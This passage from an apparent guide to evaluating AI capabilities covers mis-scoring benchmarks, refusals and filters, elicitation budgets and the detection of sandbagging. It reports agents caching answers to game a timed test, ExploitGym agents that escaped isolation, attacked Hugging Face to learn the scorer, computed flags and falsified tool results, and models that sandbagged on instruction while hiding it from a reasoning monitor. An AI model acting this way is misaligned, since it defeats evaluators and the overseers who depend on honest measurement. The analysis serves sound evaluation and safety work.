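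Some of these faults are hard to spot in the agent's finished work. Tests of automated AI research often reward faster code. One test that Shao and colleagues constructed used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the timed run, so an agent stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. The code looked legitimate because storing answers for reuse is normal programming practice, but the test was timing a lookup that took about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the computation. Using new inputs for the timed run would prevent this.

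### Scorers that reject correct work

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error by reviewing 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these runs, agents had operated websites or desktop software. Two models judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and two groups of people independently judged 104 of the runs.

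The runs were wrongly recorded as failures in 15.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of runs the agent had done the task correctly, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One agent correctly listed the five book recommendations it had to find, but the WebArena scorer failed it. Another task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others, so evaluators can't use 15.3% as a standard correction. They would have to measure the rate on their own test. If an agent passes 40% of its tasks and the rates from this audit apply to the other 60%, counting the rejected correct work adds 6.4 points, and removing the broken tasks takes 2.8 points out of the total. The corrected pass rate is 46.4 out of 97.2, or about 48%. That figure could still be too high, because Dong and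 colleagues reviewed no passes and some of the original 40% may be false.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its tests rejected correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

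The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI had selected. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the limit of the test may explain their slowing progress more than the limit of their ability does.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description omitted. An overly strict test can therefore inflate scores as well as deflate them, because it favours a model that remembers the original solution over one that works out a different correct solution. Evaluators have good reason to look for contamination when a model passes a nearly impossible task.

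OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

The best model score on this benchmark was 80.3%. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. The model's true pass rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72% (50.3 of 70 points), if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed as few broken tasks as possible.

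### Tasks that nobody can solve

ExploitGym is a much harder case, because its developers don't know which of its 898 tasks are possible. Wang, Schiller and colleagues took 520 tasks from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to gain enough control to read a protected flag, and a judge model then checks whether it used the given flaw.

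Triggering a flaw may only crash a program, and many crashes can't lead to control of the machine. The developers included such flaws without first demonstrating an attack on each one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the developers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible.

Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, the most of any model in the original experiments. Whether that looks like a low or a moderate success rate depends on the denominator:

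| Tasks solved | Of all 898 | If 30% are impossible (629 solvable) | If 40% are impossible (539 solvable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview: 157 | 17.5% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5: 120 | 13.4% | 19% | 22% |
| All agents combined: 239 | 26.6% | 38% | 44% |

The correction doesn't affect which model comes first, because both scores have the same denominator. It matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold. If 40% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent would score 60%, and no agent could reach a threshold of 70% without a shortcut. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the share of impossible tasks was the same in that test, Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable ones.

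Dropping every task that no agent has solved would be a mistake. Counting only the 239 solved tasks would raise Mythos Preview's success rate to 66%, but it would also remove the hard tasks that could distinguish the next model from this one. It is also hard to tell whether a task is impossible. In one V8 task, the supplied input crashed only a version of the engine meant for developers and caused a harmless error in the normal version, but GPT-5.4 still developed it into a full attack.

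Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up because they concluded that a flaw was not exploitable, and ExploitGym recorded a failure whether or not they were right. An evaluator who knows which tasks are impossible could give agents credit for correctly answering "impossible" and penalise them for wrongly answering it, so that they don't use the answer to avoid hard tasks.

The environment can also make a task easier than the real attack. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks with standard defences switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated those tasks with the defences on, it solved 45. Both results are useful, but the second better reflects what an attacker would face on an up-to-date machine.

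### How impossible tasks led agents to attack the scorer

An agent can pass an impossible task only by finding a shortcut, so an agent that has a large budget and keeps trying has little else to look for. This contributed to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. Many were already confident that their own task had no solution to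 steal.

The incident was a failed measurement as well as a security failure. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce a correct one without attacking the target. Even if each run has a new flag, a correct answer is good evidence of a break-in only if the agent can't calculate it. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were wrong about this, so a calculated flag would presumably have counted as a pass.

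The failures became unreliable too, because some agents stopped trying to pass and ruined their own runs to gather information for the others. The runs were also not independent, because the agents shared their work. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. About 7% of those the investigators reviewed contained falsified tool results, although all the falsifications they found were small tests.

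Impossible tasks were only part of the cause. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, and they all used a shared software store that gave them a way to communicate. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away a strong reason to cheat, but the agents would still have been able to do it.

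### An environment that gives the agent too much

In the Zero Energy test, nobody was defending the simulated company network, and a setup error gave the agents more access to it than the test's designers had intended. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the setup had no errors, this would put the true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. The calculation covers only chance variation between runs, and repeating the test does not remove an error that affects every run.

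The extra access weakens the claim that Astra could have broken in from the intended starting point. It doesn't account for the whole result, since the agents still had to find a route that nobody had planted. If Sol had the same extra access, its failures also show that the access alone was not enough. Correcting the error and rerunning the test would be the most direct way to find out whether Astra could break in from the intended starting point. Transcripts could also show whether the agents needed the extra access at any essential step.

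### A checklist for the first run

Four checks would have caught most of the faults described above, and each can run automatically once someone has written it.

| Check | Required result | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | It scores zero on every task | Credit for empty submissions or for servers that never started |
| Run a reference solution | It passes every time | Broken environments and unreliable scorers |
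| Run an agent with orders to pass without doing the task | It fails every time | Loopholes, reachable answers and predictable flags |
| Solve each task from the agent's exact starting point | At least one valid solution exists | Impossible tasks, missing tools and unintended access |

Running the do-nothing agent takes the least effort of any check and would have exposed the WildClawBench fault immediately. Evaluators should also run it against a server they have deliberately kept from starting, because a poorly written scorer may count a dead server as a successful attack.

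The reference solution needs several runs because the environment may not behave the same way each time. CVE-Bench used to give inconsistent results because the web application and the scorer did not always start in the right order. Even 20 passes in 20 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. A reference solution also can't reveal overly strict tests if the tests were written around it, as they were on SWE-bench. To find such tests, the evaluator needs a second correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the first.

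The adversarial agent should have the same tools and permissions as the agent under test, and a budget at least as large. BenchJack can do this job, and its developers also offer a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for inspecting a benchmark by hand. After the Hugging Face incident, nobody should run such an agent without strong isolation and live monitoring.

Showing that every task is solvable takes more work than any other check, and it may not be possible for the hardest cyber tasks. In that case, evaluators can report two pass rates, one for the tasks with a known solution and one for all tasks. The person who demonstrates a solution should log in with the agent's account and list everything that account can access. This would reveal extra access like that of Zero Energy's agents. If the environment is secure, it can be worth keeping a few tasks that are certainly impossible, because any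 pass on them must be false.

The evaluator should repeat all four checks after every repair, because closing a loophole may block correct work. In the invented invoice task, the adversarial agent passes by flooding the server. The simplest repair is to accept only the flag, but this would fail an agent that exploits the flaw to trap the server in a loop. If the scorer instead compared the attack's effect on the server with its effect on a copy without the flaw, it would reject the flood and still accept the loop. The evaluator should then rerun both reference solutions, the one that retrieves the flag and the one that traps the server, to check that both still pass.

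## Removing refusals and other causes of needless failure

A capable model can fail even when the scorer is sound and the task has a known solution. It may refuse, give up early, lack a program it needs or run out of time. The remedy depends on why the model failed, so the evaluator should first read the failed transcripts and sort them by cause.

### Filters and trained refusals

Developers block dangerous requests in two ways. They screen the model's inputs or outputs with a separate program called a filter, and they train the model itself to refuse. Switching off the filter leaves the trained refusals in place.

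ExploitGym, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, shows how much safety filters can lower a score. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that switch off the filters for approved security researchers. Under those conditions, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of the 898 tasks. With OpenAI's standard filters back on, it made no progress towards exploitation. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent's first tool call, and in the rest the agent never got past studying its target. An evaluator who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 could not write attacks. The result also doesn't show that the filters would stop a determined attacker, because the agent used only the default prompt.

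Some models still refused tasks with the filters off. GPT-5.4 declined 36 for safety reasons, and GLM-5.1 declined 23. An evaluator can bound the effect of refusals by counting them all as failures, then all as successes. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of 898 tasks, or 6.0%, and counting its refusals as successes raises this to 90, or 10.0%. The same change raises GLM-5.1's rate from 0.4% to 3.0%. Both upper figures are below GPT-5.5's 13.4%, so refusals alone can't explain why these two models did worse.

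It can be hard to tell whether the model or a filter stopped a run. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 Anthropic model, 10,552 times on biology tasks. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests a filter on the input. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. Either the model or a filter on its output could have caused these later refusals, and the developer's logs may be the only way to tell which.

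The scaffold also affects how often a model refuses. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi scaffold and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. The earlier Claude Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Evaluators therefore can't use a refusal rate measured in one scaffold to correct scores from another.

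Trained refusals are also getting stronger. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals increase in capability tests too, scores may stay flat from one model to the next even as ability grows.

### How to count a refusal

The evaluator can count refusals as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes. With c correct answers, r refusals and n questions, the three scores always fall in this order:

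c/n ≤ c/(n − r) ≤ (c + r)/n

OpenAI uses the highest of the three in biology, as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves out refused questions. Astra's results on OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge show how much the choice matters. The "left out" column is calculated from OpenAI's two published figures.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Indicative threshold |
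|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test is the only one where removing refusals changes whether Astra reaches the threshold. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. It needed ten of those 16 to reach the threshold of 48. It was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, so it probably has the knowledge, unless the refused questions were much harder than the others.

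If refusals are counted as successes, a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI noticed large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores and attributed them mostly to its safety training. The adjusted score is useful as a precaution, but not for tracking how ability changes between models.

Leaving refusals out has the opposite weakness, because models don't refuse at random. Fable 5.1 almost always refused LatchBio's tasks on pathogens and never refused those on model organisms such as zebrafish. Scores on the remaining questions may therefore be poor evidence of the ability that worries the evaluator. On one drug-research benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if it got all seven right, its true score could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. With so many refusals, no scoring method can give a reliable estimate, so the evaluator needs a model that will answer.

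Some filters make this harder by passing the question to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers handled Claude Fable 5. When a filter flagged a prompt, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. With these substitute answers included, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting them as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference came from Opus 4.8's correct answers, so the higher score reflects the work of two models.

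The effect was smaller in software tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that substitute models helped on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and that counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks. An evaluator can easily miss such a switch, since Claude Code recorded Fable 5's switches in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

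### Giving up early

On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after dismissing a flaw as unexploitable, so its average run lasted 14 minutes and cost $3.40, compared with 67 minutes and $21.76 for Opus 4.6. The gap of eight tasks could be partly chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags by any route and Opus 4.7 captured nine. Wang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.7 below its highest reasoning setting because of its early stopping.

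When an agent stops early, the evaluator can have the scaffold report the remaining budget and prompt the agent to try another approach. The scaffold can also require the agent to show evidence before declaring a task impossible. This pressure can lead agents to take shortcuts on impossible tasks, so the evaluator should read the transcript of every new pass.

Prompting can also favour one model over another. All the agents in ExploitGym's main comparison received the same instructions except Claude Mythos Preview, which had an extra file of guidance. Mythos Preview came first, but nobody can tell whether the guidance affected the ranking without running the other models with similar help.

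### Missing tools

An agent capable of attacking a program may still fail because its machine lacks a debugger. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and others in which adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. Scaffolds also cause needless failures. Developers train their models to work with their own tools, so a model may do worse in an open-source scaffold. Instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the developer may also contradict each other.

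Protection against cheating can cause needless failures. If agents can't install packages during a run, as in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, the evaluator has to install everything useful beforehand. Wang and colleagues supplied no specialist tools for exploiting flaws, which a real attacker would have, and acknowledge that such tools might have raised the scores.

Missing software is easy to find. The evaluator searches the failed transcripts for messages such as "command not found", installs what was missing and runs those tasks again. A second attempt can raise the score even if the new software doesn't help. If an agent has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, rerunning its failures will turn about a fifth of them into passes. The evaluator should therefore also rerun a sample of failures that didn't involve missing software, and compare the two groups.

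### Time, tokens and attempts

Wang and colleagues gave each ExploitGym run two hours. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. An evaluator could count these runs as successes to get an upper bound, as with refusals, but that would only place GPT-5.5's success rate between 13% and 49%. An evaluator would learn more by extending the time limit and measuring how many more runs succeed.

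They did this for two models, with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes at about 15 successes, so the two-hour limit had not lowered its score. Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well past two hours, without a clear plateau. All the agents together had solved 190 different tasks in two hours, and the six-hour runs raised this to 239. Nearly all of the 49 additional tasks must have come from Mythos Preview, which would raise its success rate from 17.5% to about 23%. Some of the gain may be luck if the longer runs were fresh attempts.

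In a more recent test, a two-hour limit on each run would have produced zero successes instead of 12 out of 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That run cost an estimated $50 in computing, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI's experts let GPT-6 Astra work for 29 hours before it first broke out of a browser, and for another 12 hours before it did so on the official release.

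A time limit also penalises a model for slow servers. On average, GLM-5.1 used 118 of its 120 minutes but made only 246 model calls, about one every 29 seconds, while GPT-5.4 made one every 14 seconds. GLM-5.1 may therefore have succeeded only four times partly because its servers were slow. OpenAI limited tokens instead of time when it ran ExploitGym on Astra. A token limit removes the effect of server speed but penalises a model that uses many tokens to reason.

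The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance kept improving with larger token budgets. The test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

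The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a far smaller budget to track trends. Its time-horizon tests, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, allow only 2.5 million tokens per task and use a simple scaffold. AISI says this understates what models can do, but it keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

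A capped score can't support a claim that a model lacks an ability. It may also understate the trend it is meant to measure, since AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets.

Scores also depend on which version of the model is tested. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. If the developer keeps training a model after its evaluation, the result may already be too low by the time of release.

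Allowing more attempts also raises the budget. OpenAI reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks from the security company Irregular, but solved nine of the ten at least once. The evaluator should keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the budget exceeds anything a plausible attacker would spend. If the score levels off, that only shows that more budget doesn't help with that prompt and scaffold.

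### Choosing how hard to try

Evaluators have three main ways to elicit more of a model's capabilities. They can improve its prompts and scaffold, ask the developer for a helpful-only version, or train the model on similar tasks.

| Method | Main cost | What a failure can prove | What may still hide an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and scaffold | Staff time and repeated runs | Little, if the model still refuses | Refusals, poor prompts, small budgets |
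| Helpful-only model | The developer must build and protect it | Refusals were not the cause, if the evaluator has checked | Early stopping, missing tools, unusual skills |
| Training on the task | Practice tasks, computing and access to training | Inability on similar tasks, if the training worked | Too few examples, or training that teaches a poor method |

Better prompts and scaffolds are the cheapest option and the only one available to most outside evaluators. Under AISI's protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot, fix glaring failures and record the changes that didn't help. The protocol also warns against leaks between the tasks used to develop a method and those used to test it. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the final test and reports the best result will inflate the score.

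Using a helpful-only model addresses refusals directly, but a model with that label may still refuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that Meta had reported cyber tests "without guardrails" in which the model still refused. Evaluators should therefore measure how often such a model refuses before relying on it.

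A helpful-only model is not always stronger than the released version. In OpenAI's tests of advanced biology, the helpful-only version of Astra did slightly better than the released version at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40). Both versions scored well below the indicative thresholds of 0.75 and 0.60, respectively. The differences may be noise, or the extra training may have changed more than the refusals. For the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible when a low score could lead to weaker safeguards.

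Outsiders who can't get a helpful-only model can sometimes test the released model with questions it will answer. Bowen and colleagues used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that draw on dangerous knowledge but look harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. The scores give a rough measure of a model's knowledge, but they can't show whether it could guide someone through the actual work.

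Training on the task is the most expensive method, and it can remove causes of failure that prompts can't, such as an unfamiliar tool or answer format. It can also teach the model a new ability. That makes the score too high if users can only send prompts, but not if they can train the model themselves, as anyone can when its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. Practice tasks should therefore resemble the final test without revealing its solutions.

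### When a failure limits what users could do

OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would rather know the most that people could do with it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when an evaluator can claim to know this.

Redwood Research breaks the argument into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles it, gets the best performance it can on the task, and uses the result to estimate the greatest harm in actual use. For misuse, a hired red team stands in for the attackers. If the red team has more labour and skill than the attackers and still can't get the model to do something dangerous, the attackers presumably can't either.

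Redwood Research gives the example of a red team with 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. It would be much harder to argue that the team outmatches a government's hacking unit. AISI likewise tries to match its effort to the skills, knowledge and computing power of particular kinds of attacker.

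The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. If each person who tries has a 1% chance of finding a method that works, a team of 20 testers has an 82% chance of finding none, while at least one of 500 attackers would almost certainly succeed. The red team can make up for its smaller size by working longer or more skillfully, but the evaluator has to argue that it did.

The argument also depends on the model and the methods for using it staying the same. Redwood Research therefore proposes repeating the evaluation as new scaffolds and training methods appear. This works only if the developer keeps the weights secure and can respond to a bad result. Once the weights are public, the red team would have to anticipate everything the research community might later invent, and the developer could not withdraw the model.

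The last step, inferring real-world harm from test results, is also uncertain. A red team's failure at a simulated attack shows little about real attacks if the simulation was harder than a real attack would be, or if the team had worse tools than an attacker would.

Bounding what a model might do without a human attacker is a separate, harder problem. Here, too, a developer may test a helpful-only model, list the reasons it might underperform, and argue that helpful-only training has removed them. Redwood Research considers this argument plausible for a general aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would show up throughout that training and the developer could correct it. Habits that appear in only a few tasks, possibly including deliberate underperformance, might survive.

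Training on the task itself might remove the rest, but it may fail even if the model isn't hiding anything. Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. People may also demonstrate the wrong strategy for the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like people could make them worse. Redwood Research sees no reason to expect training to bring out abilities that the trainers can neither demonstrate nor judge.

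### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish both kinds of result, since neither is enough by itself. They illustrate this with four models from 2024, using the multiple-choice questions to estimate knowledge and 39 openly dangerous questions to measure how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%.

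If a score of 60% marked the most knowledge a developer could safely allow, o1 and GPT-4o would both be too dangerous to release with public weights. OpenAI might still offer o1 as an online service while guarding its weights, but GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 60% and mostly refused to answer. The 60% threshold is only an illustration, and 39 questions is a small sample.

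| Decision | Result that serves it |
|---|---|
| Whether to release the weights | Without safeguards |
| How strongly to protect the weights from theft | Without safeguards |
| Whether trusted users may have a version with fewer safeguards | Without the safeguards they would be spared |
| Whether to open a public service | With safeguards, including while testers try to get around them |
| Whether legitimate users will get the help they need | With safeguards, on legitimate tasks |

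Anthropic has released one model in two forms, so results with and without safeguards can each describe a real product. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. When Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 5, on running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version was well short of being able to run one by itself, and the released version refused. Together, these results are stronger evidence of safety than either alone, because a person who got past the refusals would still not have a capable enough model.

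One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the model can't do the dangerous thing without safeguards, its refusals may seem irrelevant. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will want to know whether its safeguards work before it has a model that needs them. A second objection is that a helpful-only model is itself a risk, since someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage that risk. They also think a developer with security concerns can give the details to a government institute and publish only whether the model crossed a threshold.

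Readers can easily confuse results obtained with safeguards off and results that reflect public use. AISI warns that its Zero Energy results, which it obtained with safeguards off, do not reflect performance in public use. They are still the right results for deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

Results measured with safeguards on go out of date sooner, because the developer can adjust its filters without changing the model. The report should therefore give the date, the scaffold, the share of refusals and whether another model answered any of the questions. If the developer later loosens a filter, perhaps because it was blocking legitimate work, the evaluator has to rerun the tests with safeguards on.

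## Testing whether the model is underperforming on purpose

A capable model can still deliberately score low after an evaluator removes refusals, installs the missing tools and raises the budget. A low score counts as sandbagging only if the model has the ability and withholds it because of the test or what might follow from the result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary failure or refusal by this strategic dependence on context.

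A model that underperforms on purpose has the ability but hides it. A model that refuses may also have the ability, but it declines openly. A model that gives up early isn't trying to mislead anyone, and a model that lacks the ability will fail in every setting. Apart from open refusal, these failures can produce identical transcripts, so the evaluator has to change the circumstances and see whether the model does better.

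Anthropic suggests that a model might underperform on purpose because showing it could help build weapons may trigger safeguards that limit what it can do. But a model can also underperform selectively without any plan of its own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail safety tests. They also note that training a model not to refuse could lead it to do poor work without saying so, instead of refusing openly.

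### What models have done

Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers told or trained to underperform. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes the first demonstrations, which date from 2024. Van der Weij and colleagues got leading models to do badly on selected tests by instructing them to. Meinke and colleagues saw some models underperform strategically on their own initiative, in scenarios designed to tempt them. The o3 run described earlier, in which the model planned to answer wrongly to avoid scoring too well, fits this pattern.

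In a similar experiment in 2026, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have no reason to find it odd. If the threshold were 75%, the instruction would be enough to move the score from above it to below it. OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors on WMDP but few of Astra's, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. These runs show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but they don't show that it does so unprompted.

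Anthropic has looked for sandbagging in its ordinary models. To test Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it had another model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort. One biology test had high refusal rates, even in the two latest helpful-only versions. Researchers checked the other flagged transcripts by hand and concluded that the grader was mistaken about all of them.

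Anthropic also compared model versions from successive stages of training, looking for tests on which an earlier version's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later version's 70th-percentile score. The only such drops came from refusals and from two AI research tests that encouraged shortcuts. This check would detect a model that began to sandbag partway through training, but not one that had always done so or one that hid its progress by keeping its scores steady.

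Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging. However, Anthropic had acknowledged with Opus 4.5 that its checks would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never wrote about. It thought such sandbagging unlikely, because a model that sandbagged consistently would sometimes write down its intention. That argument is weaker for the 2026 models. Astra can keep such a plan out of its reasoning when told to, and Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains.

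### When the model knows it is a test

To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how reliably models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

Recent models often mention that they are in a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage for OpenAI, found such remarks in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore treated the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. These findings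 cover only what the models wrote down, so models may recognise tests more often than reported.

A model that knows it is being tested isn't necessarily sandbagging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Capture-the-flag tasks are also obviously tests, and a model that recognises one may try harder or look for a way to fool the scorer, so awareness can raise a score as well as lower it.

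A more informative method is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its score rises. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5 on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge. Its researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary use, and others associated with refusal, and weakened both while the model answered. The scores did not change significantly. This is evidence against sandbagging on those questions, provided the researchers found the right patterns.

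*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested prompts designed to heighten models' awareness of being evaluated. These prompts made models underperform more, except on coding tasks, where models wrote that they intended to fail but then produced correct code. Tests that require working code may therefore be harder to sandbag, but OpenAI's results suggest that this protection is weakening. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to fail at software-engineering tasks, only Astra showed sandbagging.

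An evaluator who can't see a model's internals can write two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the two are equally hard and the model repeatedly does worse on the one that looks like a test, the evaluator has good reason to suspect sandbagging.

### The auditing game

AISI, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging (Taylor et al.). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

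The red team made two sandbaggers by password-locking, which means training a model to underperform unless its prompt contains a particular string or format. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, to prove that it had the ability. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

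| Model | What the red team made | Sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | A model that overuses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitates a much weaker one on many tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | A model that sometimes switches language while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | The same Llama model as Cedar, but sandbagging only on hacking tasks, and with Baobab's habits | Yes | 93% | 49% |
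| Yew | A weak Llama model with idle layers that make it look larger | No | 95% | 95% |

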